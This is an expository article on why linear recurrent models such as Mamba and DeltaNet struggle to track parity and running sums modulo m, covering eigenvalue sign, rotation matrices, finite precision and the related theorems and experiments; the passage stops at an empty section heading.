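# Modular arithmetic in linear recurrent models: eigenvalue sign, rotation, state mixing and nonlinearity

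## Running sums modulo m and the recurrent models that compute them

Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder of each result after division by a fixed whole number m, called the modulus. For example, 3 + 4 is 2 modulo 5, and five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock because clocks count hours modulo 12. In a running sum modulo m, numbers arrive one at a time, and the correct output after each one is the remainder of the total so far.

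Recurrent neural networks read a sequence one token (one input symbol) at a time and carry a fixed-length list of numbers, the state, from each step to the next, which seems to suit them to this task. The older designs do learn running sums, but many of the newer linear recurrent models do not. Mamba and the original DeltaNet fail even for m = 2, where the task is to tell whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Researchers developed these models to use less computation than the Transformer, the network behind most large language models, whose computation grows with the square of the sequence length. The field at first expected the newer models to beat Transformers at this kind of tracking because they carry an explicit state (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026, *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*).

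### Five states for a sum of any length

Take m = 5 and the tokens 3, 4, 1, 0, 2, 4, 4.

| Token | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Total modulo 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

We can fill in the bottom row without the middle one, because each new remainder depends only on the old remainder and the new token. At the last step, the old remainder is 4 (from a total of 14) and the new token is 4, so the sum is 8 and the new remainder is 3. There are only five possible remainders, so five states, which fit in three bits, suffice for a sequence of any length. Storing the plain total takes more and more bits as the sequence grows. After a million tokens, the total may reach 4,000,000, which takes 22 bits.

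A machine of this sort is a finite state automaton. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the incoming token. For the running sum, the states form a ring, and each token moves the machine some number of places around it.

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. The operation must be associative, one member (the identity) must leave every other unchanged, and each member must have an inverse that undoes it. The remainders 0 to m − 1 under addition modulo m form the cyclic group Z_m, which some papers write C_m. In Z_5, the identity is 0 and the inverse of 2 is 3. The permutations of n objects form the group S_n, which has 120 members when n is 5. Z_m is Abelian, which means that combining two members in either order gives the same result. S_n is not Abelian when n is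 3 or more. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate S_3 with a few lines of Python that set x, y, z to 0, 1, 2 and then swap neighbouring variables. Swapping x with y and then y with z gives 1, 2, 0, while reversing the order of the swaps gives 2, 0, 1.

Computing a running sum modulo m is a case of state tracking, which *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) defines as working out the state of a system only from the sequence of updates applied to it. For a group, the input is a sequence of members x_1, ..., x_T, and the correct output at each step t is the product x_1 · x_2 · ... · x_t. In Z_m, this product is the running sum modulo m. Parity, which is whether a sum is odd or even, is state tracking for Z_2, and equally for S_2, since two objects have only two arrangements. In slides for the same work, Grazzi and colleagues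 compare state tracking to the game of cups and ball, where the player sees the ball only at the start and has to follow every swap. With two cups, the player only needs to track whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

Groups get so much attention because Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that any finite automaton decomposes into a cascade of simple groups and resets. A reset overwrites its state regardless of what it held before. Resets are comparatively easy for these models, so the group tasks isolate the harder part of following any finite-state process.

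### The update equation

Shakerinava and colleagues write one layer of a linear recurrent model as

h_t = A(x_t) h_(t-1) + b(x_t),  y_t = dec(h_t, x_t).

Here x_t is the vector for the token at step t, and h_t is the state. The transition matrix A(x_t) multiplies the previous state, b(x_t) adds new content, and the decoder dec turns the state into an output. Training determines A, b and dec. A full model stacks several such layers, each taking the outputs of the layer below as input. Strictly speaking, the update is affine because it adds b, though most papers call it linear. Composing two affine maps gives another affine map, so a parallel scan can combine the steps of a sequence in a tree.

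Classical recurrent networks fall outside this form. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) defines them by h_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t), where f is in general a nonlinear function of the state. The table compares three linear models with two nonlinear ones. The symbol ⊙ means coordinatewise multiplication.

| Model | Update | What acts on the old state |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | h_t = Λ h_(t-1) + B x_t | One matrix, the same for every token |
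| Mamba | h_t = exp(Δ(x_t) ⊙ Λ) ⊙ h_(t-1) + b(x_t) | A diagonal matrix that changes with the token, entries between 0 and 1 |
| DeltaNet | H_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) H_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_t^T | A non-diagonal matrix that changes with the token |
| tanh RNN | h_t = tanh(W h_(t-1) + U x_t) | One matrix, then the nonlinear function tanh |
| LSTM | c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t,  h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) | A gate f_t that itself depends on h_(t-1) |

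S4 takes its form from control theory and applies the same transition to every token. Mamba made the transition depend on the input, so one token can erase a coordinate of the state and the next can preserve it. Its transition matrix is diagonal, so each coordinate updates independently of the others. In DeltaNet, the state is a matrix, k_t is a unit vector, and β_t lies between 0 and 1. The update removes a share β_t of what the state holds in the direction k_t and writes the content v_t there. Since k_t usually doesn't point along a single axis, the new value of one coordinate depends on the old values of others, which is called "state mixing".

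The LSTM's map from the old state to the new one is not affine, even though its row in the table makes the cell c_t look like a diagonal linear recurrence with f_t as the multiplier. The gates f_t, i_t and o_t and the new content g_t are all functions of h_(t-1), which is a nonlinear function of c_(t-1).

### What an eigenvalue does to a state

Suppose the state is a single number and every token multiplies it by the same number a, with nothing added. After t steps the state is a^t times its starting value. If a = 0.9, a state that starts at 1 shrinks to 0.35 after ten steps and to less than 0.00003 after a hundred. If a = 1, it stays at 1, and if a = −1, it alternates between 1 and −1. If |a| > 1, its magnitude grows without bound. Multiplying by a is the same as applying a one-by-one matrix whose eigenvalue is a.

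A state of two numbers allows more. If the matrix is diagonal, the two numbers evolve separately, each with its own multiplier. The matrix that swaps the two numbers instead leaves the direction (1, 1) unchanged and reverses the direction (1, −1), so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. A rotation by 72 degrees, a fifth of a full turn, changes every direction. Applying it repeatedly to a point at (1, 0) moves the point through the five corners of a pentagon and back to its start. The eigenvalues of this rotation are the complex pair 0.31 ± 0.95i. Their modulus is one, so the point stays at the same distance from the centre, and their phases are 72 degrees in either direction. Shikder, Dey and colleagues (2026) similarly explain in *Symmetry in Time* that a real eigenvalue can make its part of the state decay or change sign, whereas a complex one can also rotate it and so store a phase.

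Eigenvalues describe the effect of applying one matrix repeatedly, as happens on the input 1, 1, 1, …. When the tokens vary, a product of different matrices acts on the state, and its eigenvalues can differ in kind from those of its factors.

### Three things that "linear" can mean

Mamba and DeltaNet are linear in the state, meaning that for a fixed input token, the new state is an affine function of the old one. The new state depends nonlinearly on the token, because Mamba passes the token through an exponential and DeltaNet computes β_t with a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

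S4 satisfies the stronger condition of being linear in the state and input together. Its matrix never changes, so if the state starts at zero, doubling every input vector doubles every later state, and delaying the input by ten steps delays the states by ten steps. In Mamba and DeltaNet, doubling the inputs does not always double the states. A negative result about S4 may therefore depend on its fixed matrix and not apply to the other two models.

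"Linear" can also describe the readout. A linear readout computes its scores as weighted sums of the state's coordinates, while most real models use a small neural network instead, which can do much of the computation. If the state is the running total, with A = 1 and b(x_t) = x_t, the recurrence is simple, but the decoder has to compute the remainder of an unbounded number, which is a periodic function with jumps. If the state is instead a vector pointing in one of m evenly spaced directions on a circle, linear scores are enough, because the decoder can compare the vector with each direction and pick the closest. Grazzi and colleagues allow an arbitrary decoder in their impossibility proofs, which makes their results stronger.

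### Tasks that share the name "modular arithmetic"

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, introduced the benchmark tasks that most later work uses. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks and grouped the tasks by the kind of memory an ideal machine needs to solve them. Regular tasks need only a finite automaton, while context-free tasks also need a stack, which is a memory that can grow and returns the most recently stored item first.

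Two of their regular tasks are running sums. In parity check, the model determines whether a string contains an even number of b's. In cycle navigation, a marker moves around a ring of five places, and the model determines where it ends. The instructions stay, increase and decrease are written as 0, 1 and 2, so the sequence 0, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1 moves the marker from place 0 to place 2.

Modular arithmetic without brackets is also regular, but it requires more than a running sum. The input is an expression in the numbers 0 to 4 with plus, minus and times. Grazzi and colleagues give the example 2 − 3 − 3 × 2, which equals −7, or 3 modulo 5. Reading from left to right without regard to precedence would give −8, or 2 modulo 5. Delétang and colleagues describe a machine with five states that always holds the current result, which works as long as no later multiplication can change a result already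 computed. With the usual precedence, the machine has to hold a pair consisting of the settled total and the term still open to multiplication. In the example the pair runs (0, 2), (2, 2), (4, 2), (4, 4), and the answer is 4 + 4 = 8, or 3 modulo 5. All 25 possible pairs are needed, because pairs with different settled totals give different answers if "× 0" follows. Addition acts as the group Z_5, multiplication by 1, 2, 3 or 4 acts as a group isomorphic to Z_4, and multiplication by 0 has no inverse and acts as a reset. A high score on this benchmark is therefore evidence of a mixture of abilities, and a model with a low score may still be able to keep a running sum.

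No finite automaton can do the task when expressions contain brackets nested to any depth. To evaluate an expression such as −(1 − 2) × (4 − 3 × (−2)), a machine must store a partial result at each opening bracket and recover it at the closing one, however deeply the brackets are nested. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, a classical RNN got 41.3% of answers right and an RNN with an added stack got 96.1%, compared with 20% for guessing.

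The two-operand task, computing a + b modulo p, where p is usually prime, comes from a separate line of research. It is the standard setting for studying grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training examples. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) gives explicit weights for feed-forward networks that solve modular multiplication and modular addition of many terms. These networks receive all the terms at once and have to fill in the missing entries of a finite table, whereas a recurrent model has to maintain the correct remainder over an input of any length.

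### Length, scores and precision

No finite test can show that a model would be right at every length, so Delétang and colleagues tested length generalisation instead. They trained models on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. The classical RNN and the LSTM scored 100% on parity, cycle navigation and arithmetic without brackets, while the Transformer scored 52.0%, 61.9% and 24.2% on the same tasks. The states of the RNN trained on parity fell into four clusters, one for each combination of running answer and last token, which is good evidence that it had learned an automaton. Delétang and colleagues caution that when a model fails to generalise, suitable weights might still exist that training did not find.

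Raw percentages are hard to compare across tasks because guessing gives 50% accuracy on parity and 20% when there are five possible answers. Scaled accuracy corrects for this by subtracting the guessing rate from the accuracy and dividing the result by one minus the guessing rate, so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Transformer's three scores become 0.04, 0.52 and 0.05. Grazzi and colleagues report scaled accuracy, with training lengths of 3 to 40 and test lengths of 40 to 256.

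Reported scores also depend on which training run a table uses. Delétang and colleagues report the best of ten because, they argue, it better shows whether an architecture can learn the algorithm at all. Grazzi and colleagues trained the sLSTM, a recent nonlinear relative of the LSTM, three times on arithmetic without brackets. Its best score was 0.787 and its median was 0.124. The sLSTM's developers had reported 1.00, which Grazzi and colleagues could not reproduce.

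The theory requires a model to be correct at every input length and assumes finite precision, under which each number in the state has a fixed number of bits however long the input is. A model therefore cannot compute parity by storing the plain total, which needs up to log2(t + 1) bits after t tokens. Real number formats have this limit too. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 16,777,216 returns 16,777,216, and in the 16-bit format bfloat16 a counter that goes up by ones sticks at 256. Many results about Transformers instead assume log precision, under which the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length, just enough to store the total. Two theorems about parity may therefore reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. Grazzi and colleagues note that finite precision can also help these models. A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so in exact arithmetic a transition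 built from one never has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 or −1, but rounding can produce those values.

### The competing explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why linear recurrent models fail where an RNN from 1990 succeeds. The simplest is the sign of the eigenvalues. According to *M²RNN* (2026), transition matrices with only positive eigenvalues, typical of Mamba and a gated variant of DeltaNet, cannot solve even parity. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes the proposed remedy, a factor of 2 in the update that allows a negative eigenvalue and so lets the state alternate. For larger moduli, the state has to pass through three or five values before it returns, which seems to require rotation and therefore complex eigenvalues. In *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*, Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026) emphasize how the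 coordinates of the state mix. They also discuss an earlier proposal that the cause is parallel computation itself, which trades expressive power for training efficiency. Advocates of nonlinear recurrence argue that the update has to apply a nonlinearity such as tanh to keep the state on its few permitted values. Shakerinava and colleagues draw attention to training, having found that multi-layer models often fail to learn solutions that their architecture can express.

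## Why transitions with only positive eigenvalues cannot track parity

On the input 1, 1, 1, …, the correct parity alternates between 1 and 0. Every token is the same, so a linear recurrence applies the same update at every step. To track parity, its state must still differ between odd and even steps after thousands of repetitions. Whether it does depends on the sign of the multiplier that the update applies to the state.

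### A long run of ones

Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, and each input of 1 applies the update h_t = a h_(t-1) + b. When a is not 1, the state after t such steps is b(1 − a^t)/(1 − a), so it depends on t only through a^t.

| a | b | States | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … | Settles at 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | Never moves |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | Grows steadily |
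| 2 | 1 | 1, 3, 7, 15, … | Grows exponentially |
| −1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Alternates for ever |

In exact arithmetic, each state in the first row is a little closer to 2 than the one before, but on a computer, rounding soon removes the difference. The state is exactly 2 from the ninth step on in bfloat16, and from the twenty-fifth in 32-bit floating point. The steadily growing state stops changing once it is so large that adding 1 has no effect, and the exponentially growing one overflows to infinity at step 128 in 32-bit arithmetic. The state therefore eventually stops changing in each of the first four rows. Even a more powerful decoder gives the same answer at two consecutive steps if it receives the same state and token at both, and one of those answers is wrong.

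Only the multiplier in the last row tracks parity. A negative multiplier closer to zero also makes the state alternate, but by a smaller amount each time. With a = −0.5, the states are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, …, and the gap between neighbouring states halves at every step.

Inputs also contain zeros, which should not change the parity. Grazzi and colleagues therefore let both the multiplier a and the added term b depend on the token, with a(1) = −1, b(1) = 1, a(0) = 1 and b(0) = 0. A 1 replaces the state h with 1 − h, and a 0 keeps it.

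| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state | 1 − h | h | 1 − h | 1 − h | h | 1 − h |
| Value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the two-state parity automaton written as a linear recurrence. The state h is the parity and is always 0 or 1, so one bit is enough to store it. A small error in h would alternate in sign without shrinking, which is a weakness on very long inputs.

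### The theorems for diagonal and general models

*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) proves that no diagonal model whose transitions are all non-negative can recognise parity at every input length in finite precision. The theorem covers Mamba and holds for any fixed number of layers. On a run of ones, the first layer's output settles. The second layer then receives a constant input, so its output settles too, and the same holds for each later layer.

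Their definition of finite precision is unusually permissive because it limits the digits after the point but not before it, so a growing state never overflows. They therefore have to show that the layer's output settles even when its state does not. To show this, they use the normalisation step found in real models, which divides the state by its overall size. If the coordinates grow at different rates, the fastest-growing ones dominate after the division and the others shrink towards zero. Their proof therefore relies on the kinds of decoder that real models have.

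They also surveyed existing architectures and found that every model with input-dependent transitions, including Mamba, Griffin and Gated Linear Attention, computed them with an exponential or a sigmoid, neither of which gives a negative number. The restriction therefore came from the choice of formula and is not required by linear recurrence itself.

DeltaNet's transition matrix is not diagonal, so this theorem does not cover it. Grazzi and colleagues proved a result that does, for any linear recurrence in finite precision with finitely many layers. Such a model can solve parity at all lengths only if, in at least one layer, some input x gives a transition matrix A(x) with a negative or non-real eigenvalue. DeltaNet's matrix I − βkk^T has the eigenvalue 1 − β in the direction k and 1 in every direction orthogonal to k. Since β lies between 0 and 1, these eigenvalues are never negative, and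 DeltaNet does not meet the condition.

The proof again uses a run of ones. Write A for A(1) and B for B(1). After k ones the state is

H_k = A^k H_0 + (A^(k-1) + … + A + I) B,

so everything depends on the powers of A. The Jordan canonical form, a change of coordinates that brings a matrix as close to diagonal as possible, gives a formula for them. For large k, each entry of A^k is a weighted sum of terms of the form C(k, m) λ^(k-m), where λ is an eigenvalue, m is a fixed whole number and C(k, m) is a binomial coefficient, which is a polynomial in k. (Complex weights can be split into real and imaginary parts.) If every λ is non-negative, no term changes sign as k grows, and the fastest-growing term eventually outweighs the rest. The entry then runs off towards infinity, shrinks to zero or approaches a constant. Once rounding maps it to a finite set of numbers, it is constant from some step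 on. The sum in brackets then adds the same rounded amount at each further step, so it either stays put or runs off the end of the number range. A negative λ changes this because its powers alternate in sign, and the even and odd steps can settle on two different values. Two values are enough for parity, though not for a modulus of 3.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and a complex eigenvalue meets it as well as a negative one.

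### What the result assumes about arithmetic

To keep the algebra manageable, Grazzi and colleagues compute the matrix products exactly and round afterwards. Real hardware rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating point, (1 + 2^24) − 2^24 gives 0, while 1 + (2^24 − 2^24) gives 1.

*An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) gives a shorter proof for diagonal models that allows for rounding at each operation. Multiplying two states by the same non-negative number preserves their order, and so do adding the same constant to both and rounding. Suppose the input is a string of 1s and the first 1 raises the state or leaves it unchanged, so that h_1 ≥ h_0. Applying the same update to both sides gives h_2 ≥ h_1, then h_3 ≥ h_2, and so on. The state never decreases, and because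 there are only finitely many floating-point numbers, it must eventually stop changing. If the first 1 lowers the state, the same argument shows that it never increases and must also stop changing. A negative multiplier reverses order, so the state can go up at one step and down at the next. The argument also applies to any repeated block of tokens, since several order-preserving updates in a row still preserve order.

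The conclusion can fail with a different kind of arithmetic. Nowak and colleagues give an example with 4-bit unsigned integers, which run from 0 to 15 and wrap around to 0. The state starts at 15, each 1 in the input adds 8, and the multiplier is always 1. Because the hardware reduces every sum modulo 16, the state alternates between 7 and 15 with each 1, and so tracks parity with a positive transition. Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which do not wrap around. Strictly, the impossibility result applies to positive eigenvalues combined with arithmetic like floating point.

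Parity is the simplest of a class of tasks that these models cannot do. Sarrof and colleagues showed that diagonal models with non-negative transitions can handle a regular language (a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise) exactly when the language is star-free, which means that recognising it never requires counting modulo some number. The strings 01, 0101, 010101, … form a star-free language, since a model only has to check that zeros and ones alternate and that the string starts with 0 and ends with 1.

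They then trained Mamba on 27 formal languages, 18 of them regular and 11 of those star-free. The training strings had up to 50 symbols, and the longer test strings had 51 to 100. A string counted as correct only if the model gave the right set of possible next symbols at every position. Mamba generalised perfectly to the longer strings on the star-free languages but did poorly on the other regular languages, while LSTMs were perfect on all 27. These results closely match the theory and show that Mamba's trouble with parity is not a general weakness at following automata.

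### Adding up the ones and taking the remainder

A model can instead keep a running total of the input bits and let the decoder determine whether it is odd. This method uses only positive eigenvalues and is correct in exact arithmetic.

Storing the total takes about log2(t + 1) bits after t tokens, while the alternating recurrence needs one bit at any length. Memory is rarely the obstacle in practice, because a 32-bit counter can count more tokens than most inputs contain.

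The decoder is the greater difficulty. It must map the totals 0, 1, 2, 3, … to 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and Grazzi and colleagues point out that such a function is hard to learn. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, computes a function of the total made of finitely many straight pieces. Past the last bend, the function is a single straight line, so it cannot keep alternating. A network that has learned the right answers for totals up to 40 will not necessarily continue the pattern at 41.

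Normalisation makes parity even harder to decode. Suppose the state holds the total and a constant 1. Dividing by the root mean square of the two coordinates gives about (1.414, 0.001414) for a total of 1,000 and (1.414, 0.001413) for a total of 1,001. The decoder must map these almost identical vectors to opposite parities.

Counting is useful for other tasks, because many questions about a total are much easier to answer than whether it is odd. Sarrof and colleagues prove that non-negative diagonal models can recognise well-formed strings of brackets. The state goes up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one, and the string is well formed if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. Unlimited counts need a state that grows with the input, and in their experiments Mamba learned languages that require them at the training lengths but generalised less well to longer strings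 than it did on star-free languages. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) gives a similar construction for diagonal models under log precision. One layer counts how often certain conditions have held, and a feed-forward network compares a weighted sum of the counts with a constant. The result of this comparison only has to change where the sum crosses the constant, whereas parity changes with every additional 1 in the input.

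### The sign has to depend on the token

Some linear recurrent models had negative or complex eigenvalues long before anyone proposed changing Mamba. One is S4D, a simplified S4 with a diagonal matrix of complex numbers. It fails at parity because it is time-invariant, meaning it uses the same transition matrix for every token.

Applying the multiplier −1 at every step does not track parity, because the state flips on zeros as well as on ones. With b(1) = 1 and b(0) = 0, the input 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 gives the states 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3. The sign only records whether the number of steps is odd, and the size of the state counts the ones. Other values of b do not help. Two flips cancel, so each pair "1, 0" adds a fixed amount to the state. The model therefore either counts the pairs or, if that amount is zero, returns to the same state after each one.

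Sarrof and colleagues extend this argument to complex multipliers and to several layers. A complex multiplier rotates the state by some angle, and if that angle is a rational number of degrees, the rotation returns to zero after a whole number of steps. Some number of steps, W, works for every multiplier in every layer. If the input repeats a block made of a 1 followed by W − 1 zeros, the parity flips once per block, but the rotations cancel over each block and the effective multiplier is a non-negative real number. The state at the ends of the blocks therefore settles, just as it does on a run of ones in Mamba. The proof does not cover irrational angles, but finite-precision numbers cannot represent these exactly, and Sarrof and colleagues expect such solutions to be very hard to find.

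Mamba's transitions therefore depend on the input but have no negative eigenvalues, while S4D's have negative and complex eigenvalues but do not depend on the input. Grazzi and colleagues' theorem does not rule out that a network combining both kinds of layer could track parity, since it only requires a suitable eigenvalue in at least one layer. Their test input, a run of ones, does not rule this out either, because a single S4D layer alternates correctly on it.

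*Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (Khavari, Shakerinava et al., 2025) proves that combining S4D and Mamba layers still fails to track parity. The proof again uses an input that repeats a block of one 1 and W − 1 zeros. In an S4D layer, the rotations cancel over each block. In a Mamba layer, the effective multiplier over a block is a product of non-negative numbers, so it is non-negative. If the input to either kind of layer repeats every W steps, the layer's output eventually does too. The model's final output therefore becomes the same at the end of every block, while the correct answer keeps flipping. The result also holds with skip connections, which pass a layer's input around it to later layers, and with a trained starting state.

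The proof covers only diagonal layers. Khavari and colleagues conjecture from it that some layer must always have both properties. The argument does not apply directly to non-diagonal models, because the product of three or more matrices with non-negative eigenvalues can have complex eigenvalues.

They also trained small models on strings of length 8 and tested them on lengths up to 10,000. A one-layer nonlinear RNN scored 100% on both the training strings and the longer ones. Two-layer versions of S4D, Mamba and the combination scored between 99.7% and 100% in training, but about 50% on longer strings, which is no better than guessing. These results agree with the theorem but add little to it, because there are only 256 binary strings of length 8, few enough to memorise, and the comparison did not include a linear model with a negative, input-dependent transition.

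### Widening the range to [−1, 1]

Grazzi and colleagues ran the missing comparison. Their change to the two models is small:

| Model | Original transition | Changed transition |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Diag(s) | Diag(2s − 1) |
| DeltaNet | I − βkk^T | I − 2βkk^T |

Here s is the vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that Mamba computes from the token, and Diag(s) is the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal. Doubling s and subtracting 1 stretches the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. In DeltaNet, the eigenvalue in the direction k changes from 1 − β to 1 − 2β, which also ranges over [−1, 1]. To flip the state when the input is 1, Mamba needs s = 0 and DeltaNet needs β = 1. To keep the state when the input is 0, Mamba needs s = 1 and DeltaNet needs β = 0.

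The change requires no extra computation. It also keeps the recurrence stable, because no transition can increase the state's norm. The model can still erase information, now by setting s or β to one half, which makes the eigenvalue 0.

For parity, Grazzi and colleagues trained two-layer models for 100,000 steps on newly generated sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested them on 8,192 sequences of up to 256 tokens. They tried several learning rates with three random seeds each, and kept the rate with the best median. The scores below are scaled accuracies.

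| Model | Best of three runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| mLSTM (linear) | 0.087 | 0.018 |
| sLSTM (nonlinear) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mamba, range [0, 1] | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mamba, range [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeltaNet, range [0, 1] | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| DeltaNet, range [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.999 |

This is strong evidence that the lack of negative eigenvalues was the obstacle, since the two versions of each model differ only in the range of their eigenvalues. The medians show that success did not depend on a lucky run. Allowing negative eigenvalues also raised the scores on modular arithmetic without brackets, though much more for DeltaNet than for Mamba.

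Limited numerical precision probably had little to do with the original models' failures. A test sequence contains at most 256 ones, and even bfloat16 can store every whole number up to 256. A model could in principle have counted the ones, but it would have needed a decoder whose output kept alternating for totals far larger than those in training. The Transformer, which has no recurrent state, showed a similar pattern, with almost perfect accuracy at the training lengths and near-chance accuracy beyond them.

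## Why a minus sign is not enough for other moduli, and what rotation adds

On the input 1, 1, 1, …, a running count modulo 3 repeats the cycle 1, 2, 0. If the state is a single number and each 1 multiplies it by a, the state returns after exactly three steps only if a³ = 1 and a ≠ 1. No real number meets both conditions, because 1 and −1 are the only real numbers with a positive integer power equal to 1. A real multiplier can therefore leave the state unchanged or make it alternate between two values, but it cannot cycle it through three. Adding a constant at each step only shifts the point about which the state alternates.

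### One layer with real eigenvalues

The same limit applies when the state is a vector and the transition matrix mixes its coordinates, as long as all the eigenvalues are real. Write A for A(1) and B for B(1), and take two steps at once:

h_(t+2) = A² h_t + (A + I) B.

The eigenvalues of A² are the squares of those of A, so none is negative. As the previous section showed, a repeated update with non-negative eigenvalues eventually stops changing the state in finite precision. The states at even steps therefore settle on one value, and those at odd steps on another. From then on, the decoder always receives the token 1 and one of these two states, so its output can only alternate between two values. Grazzi and colleagues prove this by treating the even and odd powers of A separately.

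This rules out counting modulo 3 with a single layer of either modified model. Mamba with the range [−1, 1] has only real numbers on its diagonal. DeltaNet with the same range can reflect the state, but repeating the same reflection undoes it.

### What further layers can do

On a run of ones, the first layer's output eventually alternates between two vectors, p and q. The second layer then applies A(p) and A(q) in turn, so every two steps it multiplies its state by their product. If that product has only real eigenvalues, the second layer's output eventually repeats every four steps. A third layer cycles through four matrices, and its output repeats every eight steps. Each extra layer can at most double the period.

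Grazzi and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives a necessary condition on the whole model when m is not a power of two. A finite-precision linear recurrence with L layers can count modulo m only if, for some layer i, there are inputs x_1, …, x_n with n = 2^(i−1) for which the product A(x_1)A(x_2)…A(x_n) of that layer's transition matrices has an eigenvalue with a non-zero imaginary part. The condition applies to single matrices in the first layer, products of two in the second, and products of four in the third.

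The theorem refers to products because two matrices with real eigenvalues can have a product with complex ones. For example, two reflections in different mirrors make a rotation, so the theorem does not rule out a two-layer DeltaNet. Products of real diagonal matrices have only real eigenvalues, since multiplying the matrices just multiplies the real numbers on their diagonals. Products of real triangular matrices also have only real eigenvalues. Mamba with the range [−1, 1] therefore cannot count modulo 3, 5 or 6, however many layers it has.

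A model that meets the condition can still fail. Counting here means reading a run of ones, which is easier than adding tokens that vary. For example, an S4D layer can count a run of ones modulo 3 but gives wrong answers when the input also contains zeros.

Powers of two are an exception because layers that only flip signs can work like the digits of a binary counter. In a model that counts ones modulo 4, the first layer computes the parity p of the number of ones so far. The second layer holds a bit q and flips it whenever p goes from 1 to 0, which is when a binary counter carries. It can detect the carry from the first layer's output, because the carry happens exactly when the token is 1 and the new p is 0. The count modulo 4 is 2q + p.

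| Ones read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, p | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second layer, q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2q + p | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Both layers use only the multipliers 1 and −1. A third layer extends the count to modulo 8. The construction can also add the tokens 0 to 3 if the second layer makes an extra flip whenever the token is 2 or 3.

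The scores on arithmetic modulo 5 without brackets fit the theorem. When Grazzi and colleagues widened the range to [−1, 1], the best scaled accuracy of three runs rose from 0.095 to 0.241 for Mamba and from 0.314 to 0.971 for DeltaNet. In their experiment on addition modulo 60, Mamba with the wider range did best, although 60 is not a power of two. This need not contradict the theorem, because none of the models generalised very well to inputs much longer than those in training. Grazzi and colleagues suspect that the models learned shortcuts that work only at limited lengths. They also ran each model only once.

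### Turning a point around a circle

Complex numbers do have cube roots of 1 other than 1 itself. Multiplying by one of them turns a point in the plane by 120 degrees, and three such turns make a full circle. With real numbers, the same turn takes a state of two coordinates and the matrix

R(θ) = [cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. To add modulo m, Grazzi and colleagues start the state at (1, 0) and let the token x turn it by θ = 2πx/m radians, or 360x/m degrees. They add nothing to the state (b = 0). For m = 5, each unit is worth 72 degrees. The sum 3 + 4 + 2 then goes as follows.

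| Token | Turn | New angle, without full circles | State | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 0° | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | 216° | 216° | (−0.81, −0.59) | 3 |
| 4 | 288° | 504° − 360° = 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 2 |
| 2 | 144° | 288° | (0.31, −0.95) | 4 |

The total is 9, and 9 modulo 5 is 4. A turn of 360 degrees brings the point back to where it was, so the recurrence doesn't need to subtract 5. The decoder takes the dot product of the final state with each of the five possible directions. The scores for the remainders 0 to 4 are 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 and 1, so it outputs 4, which has the largest score. Networks trained on the two-operand task a + b modulo p often represent numbers by angles in much the same way, as the section on grokking describes.

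A larger modulus m puts neighbouring states closer together on the circle. They are 2 sin(π/m) apart, which is 1.73 for m = 3, 1.18 for m = 5 and 0.10 for m = 60. The decoder picks the wrong remainder once the state's angle is off by more than half the angle between neighbours, which is 36 degrees for m = 5 and 3 degrees for m = 60. A small error in the angle for each token adds up over the sequence and eventually exceeds this margin.

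The multiplier −1 is exact in every floating-point format, but cos 72° and sin 72° are irrational and must be rounded. With the nearest bfloat16 values, 0.30859 and 0.94922, each multiplication turns the state by about 71.99 degrees and shrinks it by 0.19%. Even if the multiplications themselves were exact, the angle would be off by 36 degrees after about 3,800 ones. Grazzi and colleagues avoid this problem in their finite-precision result for rotations by allowing any finite set of numbers that contains the needed values. They note that a floating-point format chosen beforehand may not contain them.

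### AUSSM: multipliers of size one

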